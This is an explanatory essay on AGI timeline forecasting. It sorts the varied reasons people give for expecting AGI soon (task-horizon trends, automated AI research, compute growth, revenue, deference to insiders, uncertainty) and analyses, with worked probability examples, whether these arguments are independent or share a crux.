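# Why people who expect AGI soon give such different reasons

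## What is a short AGI timeline, and what needs explaining?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Computer scientists, company heads and amateur forecasters disagree about when such a system will arrive, but many now expect it within a few years. Those who do give very different reasons. Some point to rising test scores, the growth of computing power, or AI systems that already do part of the work of AI research. Some think today's models lack only a few abilities, and have a theory of what those are. Others trust what people inside the AI companies believe. Why their reasons differ so much is a question about how people reason, and it has an answer whether or not AGI comes soon.

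### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters define AGI differently, some more strictly than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at most economically valuable work. A stricter standard requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. One group of researchers scores AI systems on ten domains of human cognition taken from psychology; GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences rather than its abilities, and refers to AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

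The same review distinguishes between when a capability first exists inside a company, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity or labour markets. So an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

The term AGI is vague but still useful. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, even though nobody can say which step will take them into it. Ord thinks AI is already reaching this unclear boundary. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best current systems count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, he accepts that the matter is open to debate.

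A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. For every year, it gives the probability that AGI has arrived by then, and the median is the year in which this probability reaches one half. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full timeline for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Forethought, his single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, later than the peak because the distribution has a long right tail. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

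People can describe a distribution like this in ways that sound opposed. Someone worried about the near future will say that AGI could be here in two or three years, and someone more relaxed will say that it will probably take longer. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, thinks both statements are true on his distribution, and he suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of one curve. How strong a forecaster's reasons need to be depends on which claim they are making. Ord gives about a one in five chance to transformative AI within five years, and an argument could justify that probability but be far too weak to justify a median five years away.

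### How short is short?

The word "short" has moved a long way. Helen Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, the newsletter of a former OpenAI board member, observed that even "long" timelines had become startlingly short. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as Toner recalls, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within perhaps 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should therefore start at once. Their opponents answered that nothing pointed to it in the next 30. She mentions a post from 2016 whose author spent 8,500 words defending a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. (Toner herself prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI", because the vaguer phrase prompts people to ask "human-level at what?")

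Ord's example of a long timeline now comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Twenty years used to be about the longest timeline that counted as short. The shift has not reached everyone. One reader of Toner's essay objected that it had taken place in tech circles, and described a roomful of computational physicists laughing out loud at the question of whether AI might soon replace them.

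A workable middle definition of a short timeline is one whose median is within about ten years of the date the forecaster gives it. Some people mean five years or less, which is what "very short" meant in the question that best shows the puzzle.

### Sotala's question

In December 2024, Kaj Sotala, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic, wrote that he kept seeing people there who expected AGI within about five years. When he looked for their arguments, he mostly found three answers. Some people said they had thought about it a lot but would not explain their reasoning. Some observed that staff at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic seem to believe it. Others found it intuitive, given the progress so far.

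He contrasted this with surveys in which machine-learning researchers' median estimates were decades away. He had also read the excited comments about o3, an OpenAI model announced that month and trained to reason at length before answering, but found little in them beyond the same intuition. The most convincing material he had found was two passages in *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They covered what developers could do when they run short of training text, and how they could remove handicaps that keep existing models from using their abilities. Sotala thought even these passages were a list of further things to try. He wanted an argument that started from the limitations of current models and explained how people expected developers to overcome them.

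Sotala was reporting an impression from reading one forum, and he didn't count anything. He couldn't tell people who had no careful argument from people who kept theirs private, and at least one person who replied to him admitted withholding details for fear of helping someone build AGI. The complaint is also somewhat dated, since the *AI 2027* group published a detailed timelines forecast alongside its scenario in April 2025. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about smarter-than-human AI for many years, also gives the third answer, intuition. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI grants that no sophisticated formal method yields a year. It describes its preference for five or ten years over thirty as a guess that better algorithms and more hardware will together be enough, and adds that many other researchers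 seem to think about timing in the same way.

When people did set out their reasons in reply to Sotala, these ranged from extrapolated test results to the claim that AGI had been here since 2022. So we need to explain both why the usual answers are thin and why the fuller ones differ from each other.

### Four things that "reason" can mean

The question is difficult partly because "reason" can mean four things: the evidence a person cites, the argument they build on that evidence, the claim that would change their forecast if they stopped believing it, or whatever caused them to believe the forecast in the first place. These can differ even for the same person.

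Ruth, a hypothetical programmer, estimates in October 2026 that there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. When a friend asks why, she cites a chart on which the length of programming task that AI models can finish doubles every few months. The chart is her evidence, but it doesn't include a date for AGI. To get one, she argues that the doubling will continue, that models will handle month-long projects before 2030, and that systems that can do so will take over most of AI research and bring AGI a few years later.

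Now suppose somebody finds a serious error in the chart. The argument loses its footing, and yet Ruth mentions a few other test results and lowers her 60% to 57%. What she could not give up so cheaply is a claim she has never thought to mention, that present methods can reach AGI without any fundamentally new idea. She is 80% sure of this. If it is true, she puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 70%, and if it is false, at 20%. Her overall figure is the weighted average:

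0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Losing the chart costs her 3 points. Losing the unspoken claim would cost her 40, and her timeline would no longer be short.

Ruth came to her belief another way. She began to expect AGI soon in 2024, when she joined a company where the two colleagues she most admired talked about it over lunch as if it were already settled. She first saw the chart a year later and liked it immediately.

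Ruth told her friend her stated reason, which is what a person says when asked why they hold a forecast. Her crux is the claim about present methods. *Crux*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines a person's crux for a view as any belief without which they would no longer hold that view. Timelines are given as probabilities, so the definition needs loosening a little. A claim is a crux for a forecast if changing their mind about it would lead the forecaster to change the forecast substantially. Sarma and colleagues use the word differently, for empirical questions whose answers divide the whole field, and a given person's crux may or may not be among those.

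The EA Forum entry pairs the idea with that of a "true rejection", the reason that actually keeps someone from agreeing. Critics often raise a different objection, and would still disagree if someone answered it in full. Believers can likewise give an argument that isn't what convinces them. Refuting Ruth's chart, for example, would move her estimate by only three percentage points.

Each meaning also calls for a different way of asking. Asking "why?" usually brings out the evidence and, with some patience, the argument. Finding the crux requires asking for conditional forecasts, like the 70% and 20% above. The cause is the hardest to find, since people may not remember it or may never have noticed it. For example, the AI researcher Abram Demski says in the written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that over several years, his median for superintelligence (AI well beyond human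 level) depended on whom he had talked to most recently. It was decades away after he talked to some friends, and less than ten years away after he talked to others, including Kokotajlo. Those friends presumably gave him arguments as well as opinions, so the swings don't prove that he merely copied them. Still, his arguments on any given day would not have fully explained his median that day.

This makes Sotala's three answers look less like rivals. People who say "I've thought about this a lot" tell us something about the cause of their belief but don't give their argument. Those who appeal to company staff use other people's beliefs as evidence. Those who appeal to recent progress give evidence but no argument. None of the three answers includes a crux.

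### The candidate explanations

The possible explanations for this variety fall roughly into four groups. The forecast may be overdetermined, meaning several arguments are each enough to support it and different people happen to mention different ones. Arguments that look different may share a crux, a single claim on which they all depend. The variety may come from a selection effect or from question wording, so that it reflects whom the interviewers reached and what they asked. Or people may adopt the belief first, often through deference (adopting a forecast because other people hold it), and find reasons for it afterwards through post-hoc rationalisation.

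These descriptions are compatible, and Ruth's company could fit all of them. Her two colleagues may have had several good arguments, all of which assume that present methods are enough to reach AGI. The company may also hire people who already expect AGI soon. Ruth herself got her forecast from conversation at lunch and found her chart later.

None of them would settle whether the forecast is right, either. Ruth's colleagues may be excellent judges, in which case she did well to listen to them. And a person may have five arguments that would each be enough if sound, but all five may be unsound.

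When people agree that AGI is coming soon, the weight their agreement deserves depends on how each of them reached that view. Suppose an outsider puts the odds of AGI within ten years at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and then meets five people who expect it. Each of them would be twice as likely to expect it if it were coming as if it were not. If the five made up their minds independently, the outsider should double the odds five times, to 8 to 1, or 89%. If four of them copied the fifth, the outsider should double the odds only once, to 1 to 2, or 33%, even if all five are sincere.

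In Forethought, Ord advises everyone to hold a broad distribution over AGI dates because informed people disagree and bring insights from different fields. This is a good argument to the extent that their insights do differ. Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from computing power as independent methods, so they consider the shared movement towards earlier dates a stronger signal than any one method would give, though they warn that all the methods have serious limitations. They are more cautious about treating AI companies' spending as evidence. The firms that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other, and counting both as evidence counts the same opinion twice.

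## What reasons do people give for expecting AGI soon?

Sotala looked for careful arguments that AGI will come soon and found few, but several people then replied with one, and others have set theirs out elsewhere. The reasons fall into roughly nine kinds, and most people who expect AGI soon hold more than one. Some of the arguments are for a particular year, and others are only that the chance of early arrival is too large to dismiss.

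### Extending a trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then tries models on the same tasks. It uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR staff member calls this the most useful way to make test results intuitive. The writer made predictions on January 14 about software engineering in 2026 and soon found them much too conservative.

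The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a regular survey of AI experts, puts the record time horizon at 80% success at 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. It rose to 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, nearly six doublings from the May figure. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months over the long run and four months for 2024 and 2025. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, gives about 3.5 months for 2025, at 50% success. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months from May 2026, models will reach month-long tasks in autumn 2029,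 or in early 2028 if it doubles every 3.5 months.

Like Ruth, forecasters usually expect month-long projects to lead to AGI through automated AI research. Ryan Greenblatt considered these steps separately in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He thought models were unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Even if they did, he thought they were unlikely to automate all of AI research in the time left. Most of the timelines in which he could see full automation before 2028 involved a breakthrough big enough to break the trend. The results of 2025 made a fast trend look more dependable, which he saw as a reason to raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but he thought the absence of unusually fast progress that year outweighed it.

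The usual objection is that models are best at the kind of tasks METR uses, which are software problems with a clear test of success. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in most jobs, tasks overlap and depend on context that is hard to hand over. For example, a model writes excellent emails, but it can't easily follow up on a conversation it wasn't part of.

Many experts who know the trend don't simply extend it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2028. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, less than two and a half doublings short of eight. Even at seven months per doubling, the record would reach eight hours by about autumn 2027. The typical expert must therefore have expected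 the trend to slow a lot or reached 2030 some other way.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave Sotala an argument called "benchmarks plus gaps" that tries to deal with the objection about unrealistic tasks. He starts with a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of AI research tasks and extends the trend in scores to estimate when models will reach the top. He then lists the ways real research is harder than the benchmark and adds time for each.

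Suppose a forecaster expects models to reach the top of the benchmark in mid-2027. She allows twelve more months for them to learn to handle much longer projects, six for larger bodies of code, and nine for work where nobody can quickly check the result. Together these add 27 months, which puts her forecast at autumn 2029. If developers can work on all three gaps at once, she only needs to add the longest allowance, twelve months, and her forecast becomes mid-2028. The date therefore depends on both the size of the gaps and whether developers can close them at the same time.

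Lifland said he was unsure of the details. He liked the argument partly because it would improve with time, as researchers built harder benchmarks and saw how quickly models crossed the gaps. Its weak point is that a forecaster can't add time for a gap she hasn't thought to list.

### Handing AI research to AI

Both of these arguments usually involve automated AI research, which is also a reason by itself. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, then AIs will solve the problems that remain before AGI, perhaps quickly, and people won't have to. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the standard argument that running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a company that had trained a good automated researcher could run a great many copies, millions by 2027 on one researcher's estimate. She also cites a METR test in which models from 2024 outperformed human experts on AI research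 tasks when both had two hours.

The most extreme version among the replies to Sotala was a short calculation. Suppose that with only human effort, AI ability doubles every two years. Once AI does half the work, it doubles in one year. The improved AI then manages the next doubling in six months, the one after in three, and so on. The periods add up to a finite total:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years

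The person who proposed this thought AI was already in the one-year phase at the end of 2024, which put superintelligence between January and August 2026. They gave this forecast a 20% chance. Those months have passed without superintelligence, which isn't very surprising given those odds. They said the assumption most likely to be wrong was that each doubling of ability doubles the speed of research. Models had improved by handling longer tasks before going wrong, but nobody had shown that this steadily doubles research speed.

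Most forecasters who use this reason expect a slower process. The group behind *AI 2027* models when the first "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress such a system would require. The predicted date also depends on a judgement about how much automating research speeds up progress. The group's median for full coding automation moved by roughly three to five years between April and December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this mainly to better modelling of automated research, and to a lesser extent to new evidence.

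The main objection is that researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as ideas, and chips and data centres take time to build. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study which found that the biggest advances in algorithms needed large increases in hardware to develop and confirm. If that continues, a million automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for hardware. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* devoted a round of the expert survey to whether AI-driven research could set off an explosion in ability.

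### Computing power and money

Some people start with what goes into AI rather than what it can do. Each year, leading developers have used more than four times as much computing power to train their best models as the year before, and better algorithms have made each unit of it go about three times as far. Together, these increase what the field calls effective compute about twelvefold a year. Over five years, that is a factor of about 250,000, close to the increase from GPT-2, which could barely keep to a topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an Epoch AI estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times as much raw computing power as was used for GPT-4.

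This growth can't last. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a $1 trillion cluster of machines is probably close to the most the US economy could sustain, and companies could reach that in about five years. This limit is the basis for the claim that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. One respondent to Sotala put most of the probability of AGI between 2025 and 2029 for this reason. They argued that without AGI or something like a $10 trillion AI company by then, nobody would pay for the next increase in scale, and scaling would slow to the pace at which chips improve. They still thought it unlikely that the world would reach 2040 without AGI.

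The spending limit explains why the yearly chance would drop after 2030, but not why it should be high before then. To expect that, a forecaster needs a reason to think another 10,000-fold increase is enough. Hastings-Woodhouse takes that reason from the other arguments: if models are already close to AGI, or close to automating AI research, it is hard to imagine that so large an increase won't be enough.

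Revenue is a newer kind of evidence, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds to time horizons and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up coding. It appeals to forecasters because customers pay for work they can use. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but it's harder to win millions of paying customers that way. If an AI company takes in $50 billion a year and triples its revenue annually, it will pass $1 trillion in three years and $10 trillion in five. Sales on that scale would be hard to explain unless AI were doing a large share of the world's paid work.

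Anyone who forecasts AGI from revenue still has to explain what level of revenue corresponds to AGI and why revenue should keep tripling. Revenue can also rise because more people start using a model that hasn't improved. Investors may be too optimistic, so investment in AI companies is weaker evidence than their revenue from customers.

### What today's models lack, and how much came easily

Seth Herd, who studied human thought using neural networks before he turned to AI safety, answered Sotala's request for an argument that started from the limitations of current models. In late 2024, he thought language models were already better than people at almost any short task that someone could put into words. But he thought that, unlike people, they lacked episodic memory (memory of particular events) and the ability to direct their own learning over time. Herd thinks these gaps are smaller than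 they look.

Herd argued that a developer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by repeatedly prompting it to work towards a goal and giving it tools. He thought memory was harder, but developers had so far put almost no effort into it, so he expected quick gains. People aren't perfectly reliable at each step of a long task, but they check their work often, fix mistakes and remember what went wrong. With memory, a model could do the same. If it could also choose which of its experiences were worth learning from, it would be teaching itself. Herd expected AGI of this kind within five years and didn't think it would require a breakthrough.

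Herd's argument can be tested. If developers work hard on memory and self-directed learning for several years and make little progress, he is wrong about how hard those abilities are to build. It is less clear how he gets from "fairly easy" to an estimate of five years. He also kept some details private for safety reasons, so readers have to take part of his case on trust.

Another respondent estimated that a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, much less than some well-known forecasts had assumed, and concluded that existing hardware is more than enough. The respondent argued that only the right algorithms are missing, that AI-assisted research will find them, and that superintelligence would be possible before 2028.

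A writer who goes by porby has a simpler argument, based on surprise at what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do. In an essay for a 2022 prize competition, porby explained why their median estimate for the arrival of AI capable enough to threaten humanity, if misused or given the wrong goals, had fallen to about 2030. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so it can't divide arbitrarily large numbers in one go. Yet it could write working code and keep a story consistent with a little help. Porby would not have predicted in 2016 that such a limited system could do so much, and thought most readers would not have either. Porby argued that if a crude method captures this much of intelligence, intelligence is probably easier to build than people thought, and the rest may be close.

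Porby gave three pieces of supporting evidence. First, a quite different network could apparently match GPT-3 at similar sizes, so GPT-3's design didn't seem special, and other lines of research could take over if one stalled. Second, researchers were still finding improvements through hunches, as is common in a young field. Third, buyers were taking the possibility seriously. The chip maker Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had grown about 25-fold, from $151 million in mid-2016 to $3.8 billion in mid-2022.

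The surprise is good evidence that the old estimates were wrong. It is less clear how far AI still has to go, because the abilities it has gained so far may have been the easier ones. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the classic version of this argument, citing the computer scientist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers could play checkers at an expert level more easily than they could perceive and move like a one-year-old. People find advanced mathematics impressive because few of us can do it, and think nothing of loading a dishwasher, but these reactions are poor guides to how hard each task is for a machine.

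### Trusting insiders, and admitting ignorance

Some people rely on predictions from those building AI instead of working out the date themselves. AI company leaders have often predicted AGI within a few years. One person who replied to Sotala objected that he gave too much weight to surveys of academics, and argued that if the only people building a product tell you something about it, you should believe them unless you have a very strong argument against it.

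AI insiders have a financial interest in the forecast, and knowing how to build today's models may not make someone good at predicting when future ones will arrive, so their forecasts may deserve less trust than those of most engineers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, looked at five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It considered none of the forecasts especially reliable, and concluded that they neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

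Experts also rely on what insiders say. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked specialists how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Those who thought it likely most often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Most sceptics on the panel didn't mention the remark, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk.

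The last kind of reason is ignorance. Herd also offered this reason, in a second reply, and considered it stronger than his theory about missing abilities. He argued that forecasters know roughly how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, but have no good theory of what AGI requires. He concluded that nobody can be confident AGI is more than five years away, so everyone should take a two-to-five-year timeline seriously. Ord's case for broad timelines is similar.

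This argument needs the fewest assumptions and also delivers the least, since the same ignorance makes it just as hard to exclude 2060.

### Which reasons use the same data

Several of these arguments rely on the same few sets of data. The argument from time horizons, the *AI 2027* group's dating of automated coding, and the case for automated research generally all use METR's measurements. Porby, Herd and Lifland all argue from what language models can already do. Spending on chips supports both the argument from computing power and part of porby's. Insiders have also seen most of this evidence, so anyone who defers to them is using it secondhand. People still draw different conclusions from the same data.

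| Reason | Evidence | Key inference | What would weaken it | Data shared with other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Length of software task that models can finish | The doubling continues, and long software tasks lead to automated AI research | The doubling slows, or models fail at messier work | METR's measurements |
| Benchmarks plus gaps | Scores on AI research tasks | A forecaster can list what remains and estimate how long each part takes | A gap lasts far longer than expected, or nobody had listed it | Test results |
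| Automated AI research | Model performance on coding and research | Better AI speeds up the making of better AI | Research has to wait for experiments and chips | METR's measurements, test results |
| Computing power | Growth in training compute and spending | The next large increase is enough | More computing power stops producing better models, or funding ends early | Spending |
| Missing abilities | Comparison of models with human thought | The missing parts are few and easy to add | Years of work on memory and learning bring little | Test results |
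| Surprise | How much simple methods achieved | If so much came easily, the rest is probably near | The remaining abilities are the hard ones | Test results, spending |
| Revenue | Sales by AI companies | Sales measure useful work, and will keep growing | Sales grow only through new customers for the same abilities | Spending, where sales pay for chips |
| Trust in insiders | Statements by company leaders and staff | They know more than outsiders do | Their past forecasts turn out to be poor | All of the above, at second hand |
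| Wide uncertainty | The lack of a good theory of AGI | Nobody can exclude an early date | A well-tested theory puts AGI far away | None in particular |

### Has anyone counted?

It would help to know how many people rely on each reason. No representative count seems to exist.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and asked them to explain their forecasts in writing. The researchers analysed 1.7 million words of explanations, including those by superforecasters. For each question, they compared the explanations of people with high and low forecasts.

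For one question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. Many who predicted a large share for rapid progress cited the steady improvement in AI's abilities, and one used METR's results to predict systems that do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Many also cited AI improving itself. People who expected slow progress often cited a shortage of good training data, the cost of computing power and the supply of energy. Others who expected slow progress thought that even moderate progress would require a new kind of AI that was unlikely to appear in time.

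In their written answers, some forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the same idea. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were rising quickly in 2025. One expert with a high forecast argued that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so progress would speed up as models approached 50%. People with low forecasts commonly cited the same curve but thought the steep part was already over.

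Murphy and colleagues use words such as "many", "several" and "a significant minority" to describe how common these reasons are, so a reader can't tell whether twice as many experts relied on time horizons as on automated research, or half as many. A "high" forecast is also high only for that question. An expert can expect rapid progress on mathematics and still have a long AGI timeline, as most of the panel apparently do.

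In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the question here. It set a demanding standard for AGI: a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The institute's summary of the round gives these figures but doesn't tally the enabling and blocking factors. Even a full tally would mostly describe people who expect AGI later than the people this report is about.

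An older collection of arguments comes from a four-month tournament on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants had incentives to write explanations that would persuade other participants and improve their forecasts. This is a good way to collect strong arguments but a worse way to find out why the writers held their views, since the argument someone expects to persuade a teammate may not be the one that persuaded the writer.

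The replies to Sotala are easier to sort, at least roughly. Of the ten, one relied mainly on benchmarks and gaps, two on AI speeding up AI research, and one each on scaling, missing abilities, trust in insiders and wide uncertainty. One argued that AGI had already arrived, since ChatGPT was artificial, intelligent and general. The other two combined many considerations, including record spending and the tendency of past forecasts to be too slow. The reasons vary widely for such a small group, but these people chose to answer a question on one forum, two of the replies came from Herd, and anybody who agreed with an argument already posted had little reason to repeat it.

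### Doubters give several reasons too

People who doubt that AGI is near also disagree about why. In her talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* (2020), Asya Bergal, then at the research group AI Impacts, examined whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. She discussed three reasons people had given her for thinking it was, but didn't claim that they were representative.

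One was that experts disagree with short timelines. Bergal found the surveys too unstable to settle this. The economist Robin Hanson had asked researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield how far it had come in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level AI. At that rate, human-level AI was 300 to 400 years off. A larger survey asked a similar question of people with at least two years' experience, and their answers implied about 36 years. Even the veterans' answers in that survey implied only about 140 years. Bergal thought the difference might be explained by a long quiet period followed by recent fast progress, since a 20-year average includes the quiet period.

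Another reason was that growth in computing power would slow. The amount used in the largest training runs had grown about 11.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2018, mainly because developers were spending more. The largest run of 2018 had cost around $10 million. At that rate, the cost would reach about $175 billion by 2022, close to 1% of US GDP, and after that cheaper computing would have to provide most of the growth. Bergal concluded that the growth would probably slow, but she was less sure that AI progress would slow with it, because better algorithms might make up the difference.

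Her third reason was that current methods might be insufficient. Some computer scientists argued that neural networks couldn't build the causal models that human reasoning relies on, or that people are born with assumptions about the world that nobody knew how to build into a network. Others worried that, since self-driving cars had taken much longer than expected, investors might give up before AI became general if most human jobs proved as hard to automate as driving. Bergal didn't think the evidence supported a firm conclusion either way.

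Hastings-Woodhouse lists five reasons for expecting AGI soon and four for expecting it later, and each of the four has a counterpart among the arguments for short timelines. Doubters cite academics where believers cite company staff, and Herd's account of missing abilities is a reply to people who think the methods can't work. Both sides cite the limit on spending. In 2020 it was a reason to expect progress to slow, and five years later it was part of the claim that AGI will either come by about 2030 or take much longer. The doubters' reasons are nearly as varied as the believers', so anyone who takes variety as a sign that believers are rationalising would have to suspect the doubters too.

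## Could several independent arguments each be enough?

The most charitable explanation is that people who expect AGI soon have several good arguments, each enough on its own, and different people mention different ones. The variety would then be reassuring, because the forecast would still be supported if any one argument turned out to be wrong.

A conclusion is overdetermined if at least two arguments for it are each sufficient on their own. For a forecast, what counts as sufficient depends on how strong the forecaster's claim is. Suppose Ruth claims that AGI is more likely than not by the end of 2036. An argument is sufficient for her claim if someone with no other reason to expect AGI soon should give AGI by that date a probability above 50% because of it.

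Some of the nine reasons people give aren't sufficient for Ruth's claim. The argument from ignorance isn't, and the growth of computing power isn't unless it is combined with another argument. If Herd's theory of missing abilities were wrong, for instance, his argument from ignorance couldn't replace it.

### Routes and evidence

"Several arguments" can mean several routes to AGI, any of which would be enough. Developers might reach AGI by scaling today's language models, by giving them memory and control over their own learning, by having automated researchers discover a new algorithm, or by a different method, such as simulating evolution on an enormous scale. "Several arguments" can also mean several bodies of evidence for one claim. METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the opinions of their staff are evidence about how close language models are to automating AI research.

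If work on memory fails, there is one fewer route to AGI, whereas finding an error in METR's chart would give forecasters less reason to think AGI is close without changing how close it is.

People often present evidence for one route to AGI as if it were evidence for several. Arguments from time horizons, "benchmarks plus gaps" and automated AI research usually all describe the same route, in which language models become good enough at programming and research to build their successors. Unusually, Porby describes a second route, arguing that other network designs could take over if one line of research stalled.

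### Four routes to AGI

Suppose there are four routes to AGI, each with a 30% chance of success by 2036. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

No single route makes AGI more likely than not by itself, so the forecast isn't strictly overdetermined. But AGI remains more likely than not if one route fails (66%), or even if two do (51%).

Now suppose that all four routes depend on one premise, for example that computing power keeps growing quickly, and that this premise has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, none of them can work. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, so a forecaster who looks at them one at a time will notice no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now much lower:

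0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 49%

If the four routes always succeed or fail together, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 30%, and three of them add nothing. Ten independent routes would give a 97% chance, but routes that share the premise can't give more than 50%, however many there are.

Shared premises also change what forecasters should conclude when a route fails. The failure is evidence against the shared premise, so it makes the other routes less likely to succeed, whereas the failure of an independent route would leave their chances unchanged. One failure lowers the probability of the premise from 50% to 29%, and the chance that at least one of the remaining three routes succeeds falls to 27%.

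| How the four routes are related | Chance of AGI at the start | After one route fails | After two fail | After three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 66% | 51% | 30% |
| All depend on one premise | 49% | 27% | 12% | 4% |
| Succeed or fail together | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A similar point came up in an online discussion of AGI dates. A sceptic who had heard many different reasons for expecting AGI soon suggested overdetermination as one possible explanation. A commenter who took short timelines more seriously replied that the arguments for overdetermination could be recast as reasons to find particular series of experiments promising. Because the failures of such experiments aren't independent, the commenter thought the probability of AGI soon could start to fall once scaling stopped producing new abilities or became too expensive, or after a year or two without a significant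 breakthrough. The forecast in the second row of the table behaves the same way. Both were discussing a claim they attributed to others, and neither defended it.

Long before this debate, the philosopher of biology Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, compared arguments that form a chain with arguments that run side by side. If a chain has m steps and each fails with probability p, the argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks as the chain gets longer. If m independent arguments each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ, which shrinks as their number grows. Wimsatt advised fallible thinkers to avoid long chains.

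Most arguments for AGI soon are chains of steps. Ruth's argument from her chart has four: continued doubling, month-long projects, automated AI research and finally AGI. If each step has a 74% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 30% chance of being right. A second argument helps her most if it relies on none of these steps. If it shares the last two, it protects her only against mistakes in the first two. Wimsatt calls it "illusory robustness" when people wrongly presume that their different ways of reaching a result are independent.

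### What six forecasters are worth

Suppose six equally good forecasters each estimate the year in which AGI will arrive, and an outsider averages their estimates. If their errors are independent, some estimates will be too early and others too late, so much of the error will cancel. If they all make the same mistake, averaging won't remove it.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information is lost when sources are correlated, paying special attention to the case of normally distributed errors. If every pair of errors has the correlation r, then n equally good sources are worth this many independent ones:

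n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula above comes from comparing the precision of two averages. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of k independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/k. The average of n correlated estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is larger than σ²/n because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. The two averages are equally precise when k has the value given by the formula.

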